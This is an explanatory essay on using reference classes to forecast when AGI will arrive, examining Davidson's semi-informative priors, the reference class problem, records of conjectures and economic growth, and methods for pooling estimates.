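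The number of past cases depends on what "transformative" means. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser reserves the word for changes comparable in size to those that people often attribute to the Industrial Revolution. That excludes the Green Revolution in agriculture, which Muehlhauser credits with saving over a billion people from starvation. A stricter reader might also drop the Neolithic Revolution, because farming took thousands of years to spread. A more generous one might add electricity and the digital computer, for a total of four. With n cases, Davidson's range runs from n/260 to n/80, which gives these limits:

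| Developments that count as transformative | Upper limit on the first-trial probability | Upper limit on AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/260 to 1/80 | 4.7% to 10% |
| 2 | 1/130 to 1/40 | 7.7% to 13% |
| 4 | 1/65 to 1/20 | 11% to 16% |

Counting more cases permits a higher estimate but doesn't require one. Davidson's central value of 1/300 is below every limit in the table, so it is consistent with all of these readings. Someone who favours a value near 1/100 could keep it if they counted four cases, but would have to lower it to 1/260 if they counted only one and assumed a long history of progress.

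Davidson also allows that history may contain no development with an impact comparable to AGI's. The count and the limit would then both be zero, which would rule out AGI for the same bad reason that 0/64 did. A reader who takes this view needs some allowance for events that haven't happened yet, but the reference class provides no basis for choosing its size.

The class is defined by how much a technology changes the world, while the forecast concerns how hard the technology is to build. Davidson believes the two are related closely enough for the class to be somewhat informative. The class is irrelevant for someone who expects AGI to change little, because AGI would then not belong to it. A sceptic can't consistently argue both that AGI would have modest effects and that its effects would be too large to be credible.

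### Notable mathematical conjectures

AGI might resemble a difficult theorem in depending on a single deep insight, such as a new algorithm. Mathematics also has unusually good records of when conjectures were proposed and, usually, of when they were resolved. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and noted these dates. In 2020 the group marked any conjectures whose status had changed.

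AI Impacts estimated how long conjectures stay open using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that includes problems still unsolved. Averaging only the solved conjectures would give too short a time. For each age at which a conjecture was solved, the method calculates what share of the conjectures still open at that age remained open afterwards. It then multiplies these shares together to get a survival curve, which estimates the probability that a conjecture is still open at each age. A conjecture from 1950 that was still open in 2020 counts as open up to age 70 and is left out of the calculation for later ages.

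An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. Half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years, a quarter after 234, and so on. This is the pattern that a constant annual chance h would produce, with

(1 − h)¹¹⁷ = 1/2,

which makes h about 0.0059, or 1/170.

Davidson uses 1/170 as the first-trial probability and gets a 6% chance of AGI by 2036. But this probability doesn't exactly match the half-life of 117 years. Davidson's formula assumes the true chance is unknown and lowers the estimate after each failure, so a first-trial probability of 1/170 gives an even chance of success within 169 years. A half-life of 117 years requires a first-trial probability of 1/118, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8.1%. If the forecaster instead treats 1/170 as a known, constant chance, past failures don't change the estimate, and the answer is 9.0%. The same data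 therefore support estimates from 6% to 9%, even assuming that conjectures resemble AGI.

These are also the conjectures that people remember, and Bergal describes how that could bias the estimated rate in either direction. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate look too high. But especially hard problems may also be more notable, which would make it look too low. The comparison with AGI is also imperfect because a disproof resolves a conjecture just as a proof does, while the nearest equivalent for AGI would be a demonstration that it is impossible, which nobody would count as a success.

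Davidson considers this class the least informative, even though it has data behind it. Bergal claims only that it applies to open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that these resemble problems in mathematics.

In 2026 AI began to settle famous conjectures, which complicates a reference class of human efforts. Fortune (2026) reported that in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used AI to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Under the conjecture, if a function made of polynomials has the same non-zero value everywhere for a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, it never sends two starting points to the same destination. Alpöge's function has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends three starting points to one destination.

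According to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 August that its unreleased model Astra had made ten further advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done."

The Jacobian conjecture's age of 87 years is unremarkable, since 60% of conjectures last longer on the curve that AI Impacts fitted. But the pace of solutions has changed, and simply adding the new results to the old record would hide this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the record contained 100 solutions over 17,000 years of open conjectures, counting each conjecture's years separately, for a rate of 1/170 per conjecture per year. Suppose also that 100 conjectures were open at the start of 2026 and that AI settled ten of them during the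 year. The rate for that year would be 1/10, but the rate for the whole record would only rise to 110/17,100, or about 1/155, which doesn't describe mathematics either before AI or with it.

For Davidson's purposes, the AI proofs should probably stay out of the class. They are evidence about what AI can do, which the isolated forecaster isn't supposed to have. A forecaster who let them raise the base rate, and later updated on progress in AI, would count the same evidence twice. A simple way to exclude them with the Kaplan–Meier method is to end the observation period shortly before AI began to contribute and treat every conjecture open on that date as unfinished. The rate would then stay close to 1/170, because only a few years would have passed since the 2020 update. Choosing the date would take some judgement, because mathematicians often use AI models while working on a problem themselves.

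The 1/170 figure is now probably much too low for predicting how long today's open conjectures will last. AI research may face a similar problem, because a calendar year counts as one trial even if AI systems do much of the work in it.

### Which efforts count as failures?

Davidson acknowledges that "ambitious", "high impact" and "serious" are vague words. Two forecasters with a complete history of technology could still disagree about which efforts were ambitious until they agreed on a definition. Missing data are a different problem, in which the forecasters agree on what to count but nobody has counted it. More research could fix that, and Davidson says that much more could be done.

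Selection bias comes from how cases get onto a list, so a longer list doesn't remove it. If Davidson had found a thousand successes instead of eleven, the success rate on the list would still have been 100%.

Drug development leaves a record of failures because companies start trials before they know whether a drug works. According to the Knowledge Portal, which reviews research on the subject, Kola and Landis (2004) analysed ten large companies in the United States and Europe between 1991 and 2000. The success rates were 60%, 40% and 59% for the three phases of trials and 77% for registration, which multiply to an overall rate of 11%. Someone who had only a list of registered drugs could work out how long success took, but not that about eight in nine attempts had failed.

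Ambitious technologies have no such record, so the forecaster has to guess what share of efforts succeed. If the share that succeeds within 100 years is s, the first-trial probability 1/N follows from

s = 100/(N + 99).

The guess can also be expressed as a number of forgotten efforts. Nine of the eleven durations on Davidson's list are shorter than 100 years. If those nine were 25% of all ambitious efforts, there would have been 36 efforts in total, so 25 that are not on the list must have failed or taken more than a century. The next table does this for four shares:

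| Efforts that succeed within 100 years | First-trial probability | Efforts missing from the list | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/101 | 7 | 8.9% |
| 25% | 1/301 | 25 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 1/901 | 79 | 1.6% |
| 3% | about 1/3200 | 289 | 0.5% |

The list also leaves out many successes, so the third column shows proportions, not a true count. Readers can still debate those proportions. Someone who accepts Davidson's 25% must believe that about 25 efforts fell short for every eleven like those on the list, and someone who thinks AGI has a 0.5% chance must believe that nearly 300 did.

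The forecast varies about eighteenfold across this table, and forecasts for other questions about AGI can vary much more. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used reference classes to estimate the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. Different ways of interpreting and combining the classes gave starting probabilities from 1/10,000 to 1/6.

Better records would narrow the range of plausible shares, but vague words such as "feasible" would still affect which failures are counted. Isaac Newton took alchemy seriously, so the attempt to make gold from lead may count as a failed effort if experts of the time decide what was feasible, but it is excluded if today's experts decide. Judging feasibility with hindsight removes many of the failures and makes the remaining efforts look more successful than anyone could have known at the time. Experts judging AGI's feasibility don't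 yet know the outcome, so a fair comparison would judge past efforts by what experts thought at the time.

A strict reading of "ambitious" can have the opposite effect. It excludes easier projects, which probably succeeded more often and more quickly, and so lowers the success rate. If projects are called ambitious because they took a long time, the class will have long durations by definition.

The definition of "serious" affects when an effort counts as starting and when it counts as ending. The study of genetic circuits, for example, could date from the 1970s and 1980s, when biologists were developing the techniques it needed, or from 2000, when two papers made it a recognised field. Counting from 2000 would make a later success look up to three decades faster. Ben Snodin, who studied how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become established, asks when a field becomes self-sustaining.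 That is easier to check than seriousness, but a field has to survive for some time to meet this test, so fields that failed early may be left out.

The end of an unsuccessful effort is harder to date. Physicists have pursued fusion power since the 1950s and had no commercial plant by 2020. The Kaplan–Meier method would count this as about 70 years without success, as it does for an open conjecture. It would be wrong to call it a failure within 100 years, because the 100 years aren't over, or to leave it out.

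Abandoned efforts are harder to handle, and the way a forecaster treats them can double the estimate. Suppose one of four efforts succeeded after 50 years and researchers gave up on the other three after 20 years each. If the forecaster counts efforts, one in four succeeded within a century, which gives a first-trial probability of about 1/300 and a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. If the forecaster counts years of work, there was one success in 110 years (50 + 3 × 20), which gives about 1/110 and 8.5%.

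Davidson defines a trial as a year of sustained effort by a serious field. This favours counting only the years of work, because no trials take place once the researchers have given up. The supplement treats continued effort as a mildly good sign, because researchers would probably not persist for long with a hopeless goal. But this tendency is also a reason to distrust the higher figure. If fields mostly abandon goals that look hopeless, the three efforts that ended after 20 years were probably much less likely to succeed than the one that continued. Counting them as 60 ordinary years of work would then make failure look too rare.

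## Which other classes could be used, and can any rule pick the right one?

With better records and stricter definitions, forecasters could more easily agree on what belongs in a class, but they would still have to agree on which class to use. Philosophers have argued about that choice since the nineteenth century.

The logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with the life expectancy of a fifty-year-old Englishman who has consumption, the old name for tuberculosis. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) lists some of the groups he belongs to: all humans, all males, Englishmen of at least fifty, and consumptive patients. Each group has its own life expectancy.

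Hans Reichenbach, who introduced the term "reference class" in 1949, proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Venn's patient, this means going from humans to males to Englishmen over fifty, and stopping before there are too few records. The rule works when each class is contained in the one before, but classes often only overlap. Suppose a doctor has good records for Englishmen of fifty and for consumptives of all nations, but none for people who are both. Neither class contains the other, so the rule doesn't determine which to use, and the two may give very different answers.

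For AGI, the narrowest class contains only AGIs, so it is empty unless we count the disputed systems of 2026. The next broader class contains AI systems that matched people at a single demanding mental task, such as chess. Claude Shannon described how to program a computer to play chess in 1950, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. But Davidson's isolated forecaster isn't supposed to know how AI has done at such tasks. Davidson's own classes are broader still, and they overlap without one containing another. Many serious fields pursue goals that would not transform society, and farming transformed society although no research field was trying to invent it.

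Reichenbach's rule also doesn't specify how many cases are needed for reliable statistics. Theising requires at least 20 members before a set of companies counts as a reference class. Davidson's list of successful projects has eleven entries, and the list of transformative developments has two. Only the mathematical conjectures, the class Davidson trusts least, probably meet Theising's minimum.

One might hope to escape the problem by giving up the idea that probabilities are frequencies. The philosopher Alan Hájek, one of the academics who reviewed Davidson's report, argued in a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, that this doesn't work. He went through the main interpretations of probability and found a version of the problem in each:

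- If a probability is a frequency, it depends on the class in which we count.
- If it is a share of equally possible cases, it depends on how we divide up the possibilities.
- If it is the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, it depends on which evidence we include and how we describe it.
- If it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, it depends on how we specify the set-up. "A research field" and "a research field with this budget" may have different tendencies.
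- If it is a degree of belief, the problem disappears only when any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance and someone who gives it 90% would then be equally reasonable. If beliefs should follow the frequencies of similar events, we again need to know which events are similar.

The last case matters most here because Davidson wants reasonable degrees of belief. Hájek himself responded by treating conditional probabilities as basic. The chance that Venn's patient reaches sixty, given that he is an Englishman of fifty, can have a definite value even if his unconditional chance of reaching sixty does not. This makes it easier to see what two forecasters disagree about, but it doesn't tell someone who has to act on the forecast which condition to use. Joseph Halpern, another reviewer, objected to single probabilities altogether.

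A forecaster who is unsure which class is right should also learn more from past failures to build AGI, a point Davidson credits to Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard, we could be confident about its difficulty, and decades of failure should barely change the estimate. Those failures should change it more if AGI might belong to several very different classes, which Davidson's formula represents with fewer virtual successes. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, reducing the number of virtual successes from 10 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 5.1% to 3.6%.

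### Ancient ambitions and other candidates

Davidson's reviewers suggested several other classes, listed in a footnote to the version of the report on Open Philanthropy's website. One is very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Another is hard business problems. A third is based on the time between first imagining a technology and building it, as with computers (from Babbage to Turing) or flight (from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers). The last two are the automation of work and the growth of the world economy.

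Davidson did not work out what first-trial probabilities these classes would suggest. Rough calculations at least show the direction in which some of them push. The next table uses one virtual success and a 1956 start, and its inputs are illustrations, not measurements:

| Class | Assumption | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient ambitions, all years equal | one of six achieved in 7,000 years | 1/35,001 | 0.05% |
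| Ancient ambitions, early years discounted | one of six achieved in 203 to 284 modern years | 1/1421 to 1/1016 | 1.1% to 1.5% |
| From idea to realisation: flight | even chance within 2,300 years | 1/2301 | 0.7% |
| From idea to realisation: computers | even chance within 100 years | 1/101 | 8.9% |
| Hard computer science problems | a quarter solved within 20 years | 1/61 | 11% |

Of the six ancient ambitions, people have achieved only the flight to the moon. (Physicists can make gold in particle accelerators, but not cheaply.) If people had held all six ambitions since 5000 BC, and every year counted equally, AGI would have almost no chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson's discount for early years, when technology advanced slowly, raises this probability more than twentyfold, but it remains well below the central estimate of 4.2%.

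One reason to group AGI with these ambitions is that people have long imagined artificial minds, such as Talos, the bronze giant who guarded Crete in Greek myth. But Davidson argues that finding the philosopher's stone would deserve a much lower probability than AGI, because no serious research field has the stone as a central aim and nothing shows that it is possible, whereas human beings show that a physical system can be generally intelligent. Davidson adds that the resources going into AI are growing quickly, while people now put less effort into many of the old ambitions.

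The estimate from this comparison depends a lot on the forecaster's initial probability that AGI is impossible. Suppose two forecasters both use a first-trial probability of 1/300 if AGI is possible. One starts with a 20% chance that it is impossible and gets a 3.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The other thinks AGI is more like teleportation, starts with an 80% chance that it is impossible, and gets 0.7%.

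The class also has a selection problem, the opposite of the one in Davidson's list of successes. People once dreamed of flying, talking to someone on another continent and seeing inside a living body. These ambitions no longer seem crazy because people achieved them, so they are easy to leave out of the class, which leaves mostly failures.

The estimate also depends heavily on how we describe an ambition. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post in which Davidson presented the work, suggested applying the same prior to mind reading, accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead, and medicine that extends lives faster than people age. Davidson agreed that the framework could cover other technologies. But these three closely resemble mind control, soothsaying and immortality. They would get a chance of several per cent under their modern names, which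 make them look like the goals of research fields, but only about 1% under the ancient ones.

Using the time from idea to realisation can raise or lower the estimate. The century from Babbage to Turing supports a figure about twice Davidson's central estimate, and the 2,300 years from the Greeks to the Wright brothers support one about six times lower. Giving less weight to ancient years would narrow the gap. The starting points also have to be comparable. Someone who dates flight from the myth of Icarus should date AGI from the myth of Talos, not from the Dartmouth conference. The class contains only ideas that people eventually realised, so it makes success look more likely than it was.

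Using hard business problems as the reference class probably raises the estimate, because companies usually take on problems that they expect to solve within years and give up on the ones that take too long. There seem to be no good figures for the class as a whole, so the table uses a similar class, hard computer science problems, for which Davidson invented a success rate of 25% in 20 years to illustrate the method. AGI resembles a business problem more than it used to, since companies now spend billions of dollars on it, but for most of the period since 1956 it was a distant academic goal that few companies would have funded. Davidson also suggests caution because AGI may be more like a large collection of hard problems than any one of them.

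We can also use the rate of automation, if we identify AGI with the point at which machines do 90% of today's jobs. If machines take over 1% of the remaining jobs each year, reaching 90% takes 229 years. At 5% a year, it takes 45. Getting there between 2021 and 2036 would require about 13% a year. This class therefore makes AGI by 2036 look very unlikely unless automation speeds up sharply. But jobs are an imperfect sign of AGI as Davidson defines it. Employers might take decades to adopt programs that can already do the work, and many specialised machines could together do most of today's jobs without any of them being able to learn a new one.

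### What does the record of economic growth suggest?

Some superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, use the long record of economic growth as their reference class. If AGI could replace human workers, the number of workers would no longer limit output, and in many economic models growth would speed up a great deal. So a forecaster can ask how often growth has sped up that much.

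The answer depends on how far back the forecaster looks. Davidson points out that income per person in the United States has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, but none raised that rate for long. A forecaster who uses those 150 years as the reference class will expect growth to continue at about the same rate.

A record that covers thousands of years looks quite different, because growth was extremely slow for most of history and then accelerated. Davidson cites models by Ronald Lee, Michael Kremer and David Roodman that extrapolate this longer record and predict much faster growth during the twenty-first century. A simple version assumes that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, Y:

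dY/dt = kY², which gives Y = 1/(k(T − t)).

Here k is a constant and T is a date that depends on the starting point. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and output becomes infinite after 2,000 years. Nobody expects infinite output, so the model must fail before T, but the same history can still support a forecast of sudden change. The economist Robin Hanson drew a similar conclusion in 2008 by treating the arrivals of farming and industry as two jumps in the speed of growth. He expected a third, with machine intelligence as a likely cause.

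The 150 years of steady growth are weaker evidence against AGI than they may seem. Suppose we treat each year as a failed trial, in which growth could have jumped but didn't, and start from a 1/300 chance of a jump in the first year. The chance of a jump in the next 16 years is then 16/465, or 3.4%, compared with 4.2% when we count only the 64 failures since 1956. To get a much lower estimate, a forecaster has to believe that something keeps growth steady, such as new ideas becoming harder to find as fast as research expands. That theory of how economies work needs support beyond the base rate.

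The growth record is also evidence about the effects of AGI rather than its invention. If businesses were slow to adopt AGI, or if bottlenecks such as energy and construction limited output, AGI could arrive years before growth changed. A forecaster who expects such delays can accept that growth will stay near 2% until 2036 and still give a high probability to AGI by then.

### Do outside views help when each side can choose one?

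A sceptic can cite immortality and 150 years of steady growth, while someone who expects AGI soon can cite Babbage and the long acceleration, an exchange of the kind Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, went further in a 2021 post called *Taboo "Outside View"*. He argued that the phrase had come to cover too many things. Besides comparing a case with similar past cases, people used it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a known bias, deferring to the majority and distrusting claims that sound strange. Most of the evidence for the outside view concerned comparison with past cases, but people gave the other methods the same credit. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method.

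His advice would help with the growth record, because "the outside view says AGI is unlikely" could mean that big jumps in growth are rare, that a trend will continue or that most economists are doubtful, and each of these needs different evidence. Distrusting a detailed story about the case at hand doesn't help anyone choose between two reference classes, even if, as a defender of the phrase could reply, it is a useful habit that all the methods share. Two people who both call their method reference class forecasting can disagree about whether AGI is like flight or like computers.

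A better defence is empirical. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) cites research in which training that included base rates made forecasters more accurate, and a study that found a benefit from using base rates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran many of the tournaments behind this research, thinks the method works even for events that seem unique. One of his examples is Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, states that withdrew from international agreements, or forced currency conversions.

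Forecasters in such tournaments have no official list of classes, so having to choose one doesn't make the method worthless. But unlike AGI forecasters, they soon find out which comparisons misled them, and they have less reason to prefer one answer. Someone who has spent a career warning about AGI, or dismissing it, will find some comparisons more natural than others. Theising and colleagues warn that people who choose comparisons by judgement tend to pick the ones that come to mind easily.

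Davidson tried to guard against this by using a balanced set of classes, some of which could give high values and others low ones. Balance is better than picking only favourable classes, but judging it requires some idea of what counts as a high or low value. A set that looks balanced to someone who expects about 5% will look lopsided to someone who expects 50%. In replies to comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson said that it had been hard to find classes that supported a first-trial probability above 1/50. He also acknowledged that knowing about the failure to build AGI might have influenced his preferred range, which would make it too conservative.

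### A test on 21,808 companies

In some fields, forecasters can test which class is best. Theising and colleagues did this for company sales growth, using about 300,000 yearly observations of 21,808 American firms between 1950 and 2019.

For each firm and year, they built a reference class from earlier observations of firms that resembled it in one respect. To forecast a firm's sales from its operating margin, for example, they could take all firms from the previous ten years whose margin was within one percentage point of that firm's. They included only cases whose outcomes were already known at the time of the forecast. They used those firms' growth over the following one, three, five or ten years as the forecast for the firm.

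They checked each forecast by finding where the firm's actual growth fell within its class. A firm that grew faster than 70% of the class scored 0.7. If the classes gave the right distributions, the scores of all firms would spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. One measure of error was the largest gap between the actual and the even distribution:

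max |Fₘ(x) − x|,

where Fₘ(x) is the share of the m scores that are at most x. The team ranked classes by the size of such gaps. They ignored the usual tests of statistical significance because, with more than 100,000 scores, even a trivial gap would count as significant.

The comparison included two common ways of choosing a class: grouping firms by industry and sorting them into eleven groups by size. Theising and colleagues found that past operating margins predicted the distribution of future sales especially well. Theising then combined several characteristics into a smaller number of variables and matched firms on those. This improved the results by between 38% and 71%, depending on how far ahead the forecast was.

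With enough past cases, forecasters can make progress on the reference class problem by finding out which similarities matter, and these may not be the ones that common sense suggests first. But evenly spread scores are not enough to show that a class is useful. A class containing every firm could produce them if growth rates stayed stable over the years, although it would not show how one firm differs from another. The firm still existed ten years later in only 48% of observations, so the ten-year forecasts describe companies that lasted, much as Davidson's list describes projects that succeeded.

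The method also assumes that the link between a firm's characteristics and its later growth stays much the same. We can't check any such link for AGI, and a single arrival would settle little. AGI arriving in 2030 would be compatible with forecasts of both 4% and 40%, although it would favour the 40% forecast.

### Could forecasters of 1920 have picked the right class?

The closest available test would use other technologies. A researcher could list the ambitious technologies that people were predicting around 1920 and count how many existed a century later. This would supply the success rate that *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lacks.

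Scientists and doctors in the early twentieth century had many ambitions. In 1919 Robert Goddard described a rocket that could reach the moon. Frederick Soddy had already written about the energy stored in atoms. During the 1920s surgeons grafted monkey glands into men to try to restore their youth, and in 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined the first baby grown outside the womb arriving in 1951. Rockets reached the moon and reactors now produce electricity, but the gland grafts did not work and nobody has grown a baby outside the womb from conception to birth.

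These four examples would give a success rate of 50%, but that figure means very little because famous predictions are not a fair sample. Anyone who draws up the list today will tend to remember predictions that came true or failed in an amusing way. A proper test would need a rule fixed in advance, such as including every technology that appeared in certain journals between 1915 and 1925 and had several research groups working on it. People who, as far as possible, didn't know the outcomes would have to judge which technologies were ambitious, and other people would then decide which had succeeded.

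The list wouldn't need to be very long to be useful. Out of 30 technologies, we would expect seven or eight to succeed within 100 years if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and about three if it is 1/1000. Suppose we favour 1/300 if at least five succeed and 1/1000 otherwise. If the technologies succeed or fail independently, we would choose wrongly between 10% and 13% of the time. That would be an improvement, since Davidson's preferred range currently runs from 1/1000 to 1/100. But related technologies tend to succeed together, so in practice the list would have to be longer.

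Such a test could also compare classes, as the work on company sales does. The researcher could note whether each technology was the central aim of a field, how much people expected it to change society and how long they had wanted it. If being a central aim predicted success and expected impact didn't, that would support the weight Davidson gives to the first class. But with 30 technologies and a handful of successes, the test would detect only large differences.

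Even if a researcher reliably measured how often the ambitions of 1920 succeeded, they would still have to judge whether AGI is a typical member of that group. Research also has far more scientists and money than it did then, and AI systems have recently begun to do some of the work.

### Is AGI too unlike anything else?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no reference class can give a usable probability of human extinction from AI. To convince a sceptic, a forecaster can appeal to past cases, a well-supported theory or personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for this risk. We have a theory that lets us estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but we have no similar theory for AI.

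Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class and call the difference between events "a matter of degree, not kind." The past is an excellent guide to coin tosses. For car accidents, choosing a different set of past drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events like a Greek exit from the euro are harder to estimate, and extinction from AI is much harder still. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI, or whether people would lose control of it.

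The estimates vary widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave 0.12% or less.

Part of this argument applies directly to the arrival of AGI, because one of the two uncertainties Narayanan and Kapoor name is whether anyone can develop such a system. Davidson's classes do badly by their standard. They give probabilities of AGI by 2036 from about 0.5% to 12%, a 24-fold difference, and an insurer that uncertain about car accidents could not set a price. Some of the reviewers' alternatives give even lower probabilities.

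The arrival of AGI is still an easier question than human extinction. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a reference class for extinction has to use quite different events as its positive cases, such as the extinction of other species. Research fields, however, have often achieved their goals. We don't know how often they failed, but we could find out more, for example with the 1920 test.

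Narayanan and Kapoor also object that exaggerated estimates of tiny risks are practically impossible to detect. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. This objection is weaker for AGI, because the chance of AGI within a decade or two probably isn't tiny. If someone keeps saying 8% about events that happen 4% of the time, a few hundred forecasts are enough to expose the error. But those forecasts would be about other events, and a good record on elections may be weak evidence of good judgement about AGI.

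Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their conclusion to public policy. They think that a government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, and that a numerical guess isn't a justification. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to its use by companies and other private organisations. Davidson was writing for a private grant-maker, which can act on weaker grounds. A government that does nothing also seems to be relying on a guess, namely that the danger is small or distant. This doesn't make the probability estimates any more reliable, and it supports precautions that impose little burden better than those that impose a lot.

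Reference classes are more useful for ruling out extreme answers than for choosing a precise one. Suppose a grant-maker would ignore AGI if its chance of arriving by 2036 were below 0.1%. Only one calculation above gives a figure that low, and there is good reason to reject it because it treats a Bronze Age year like a modern one. Reference classes are less help in deciding whether the chance is above 10%. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, wrote that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, which is partly why Davidson chose the year 2036. Hard computer science problems and the optimistic reading of Davidson's first class put the chance of AGI by that year slightly above 10%. Most of the other classes put it below 10%, and no rule for choosing between the classes establishes which estimate is right.

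## How should reference classes be weighed and combined?

When no rule identifies the right class, a forecaster can use several and give more weight to those that seem more relevant. A class is relevant to AGI if its members share features with AGI that affect how long they take to build. These features probably include whether a research field is deliberately pursuing the goal and how many separate problems it has to solve. Other similarities don't help. AGI and video games both run on computer chips, but the time it takes to develop a video game is little evidence of when AGI will arrive.

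Davidson ranks the four main classes by how informative they are:

| Reference class | Rating | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a field is trying to build | Most informative | AGI is an explicit aim of AI research | Fields vary in their success, and AGI may be unusually ambitious |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Somewhat informative | A technology's impact is related to how hard it is to develop | Few past developments, and possibly none, had an impact like AGI's |
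| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Weakly informative | A method that makes unrealistic predictions elsewhere is suspect | The numbers are very uncertain |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Least informative | It has the best data | Resolving a conjecture is probably unlike developing AGI |

Davidson ranks mathematical conjectures last, although they have the best data. A longer list of conjectures would make the figure of 1/170 more precise without making mathematics more like AI research. Davidson also had no way to test these ratings, whereas Theising and colleagues could test theirs for company sales.

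The last step in Davidson's method is to combine the classes, either with a weighted sum or informally. Davidson did it informally, having found a precise formula unhelpful. A formula is hard to apply partly because two of the classes give only upper limits. A limit of 1/130 is consistent with a first-trial probability of either 1/200 or 1/20,000, so it can't be averaged as if it were an estimate.

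Davidson's central value of 1/300 is not an average of the estimates either. The estimates from the other two classes were 1/50, 1/300 and 1/170, and any average that included all three would be higher than 1/300. For example, putting a quarter of the weight on the conjectures and the rest on 1/300 would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Davidson says that the right figure is "perhaps higher". The lower limit of 1/3000 and general caution may have lowered the central value, but a reader can't tell how much each class contributed.

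### Pooling three estimates

An explicit formula would show how much each class contributes, but the forecaster would still have to choose the formula. Suppose that three classes give first-trial probabilities of 1/50, 1/300 and 1/3000, and that they seemed equally relevant before any research began. The next table treats each calendar year as a trial, starts in 1956 and assumes one virtual success. Its second column gives the probability of 64 years of failure under each class, which is (N − 1)/(N + 63) for a first-trial probability of 1/N.

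| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 | Weight in 1956 | Weight after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 43% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 19.4% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 4.2% | 33.3% | 36.8% |
| 1/3000 | 98% | 0.5% | 33.3% | 43.8% |

The simplest way to pool the reference classes is to average their three first-trial probabilities, which gives about 1/127 and a 7.8% chance of AGI by 2036. The highest estimate, 1/50, dominates this average because it makes up 85% of the total. Another problem is that the forecaster behaves like someone who was fairly sure of 1/127 from the start, although none of the classes gave that figure. The 64 failures lower the pooled estimate, but they don't make the class behind the 1/50 any less credible.

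A forecaster can instead make a separate forecast from each class and average them, which gives (12.4 + 4.2 + 0.5)/3, or 5.7%. Each forecast accounts for the failures, but the class that started from 1/50 keeps a third of the weight, even though it implied a better than even chance of AGI by 2020.

Reweighting corrects this. The forecaster multiplies each class's starting weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, applied to the classes themselves. The weight on 1/50 falls from 33.3% to 19.4%, and the pooled forecast is

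0.194 × 12.40% + 0.368 × 4.22% + 0.438 × 0.52% = 4.2%.

Davidson calls the set of weights a *hyperprior*, meaning a prior over priors, and uses one for the report's overall estimate.

The geometric mean is another option. Multiplying the three first-trial probabilities together and taking the cube root gives 1/356, which leads to a 3.7% chance of AGI by 2036. With this method, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out, which is attractive when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Unlike an ordinary average, it also gives practically the same result whether the forecaster averages probabilities or waiting times. The three first-trial probabilities imply an even chance of AGI within 49, 299 and 2,999 years of research. An ordinary average of those waiting times is about 1,116 years, which gives a 1.3% chance of AGI by 2036, about a sixth of the result from averaging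 the probabilities.

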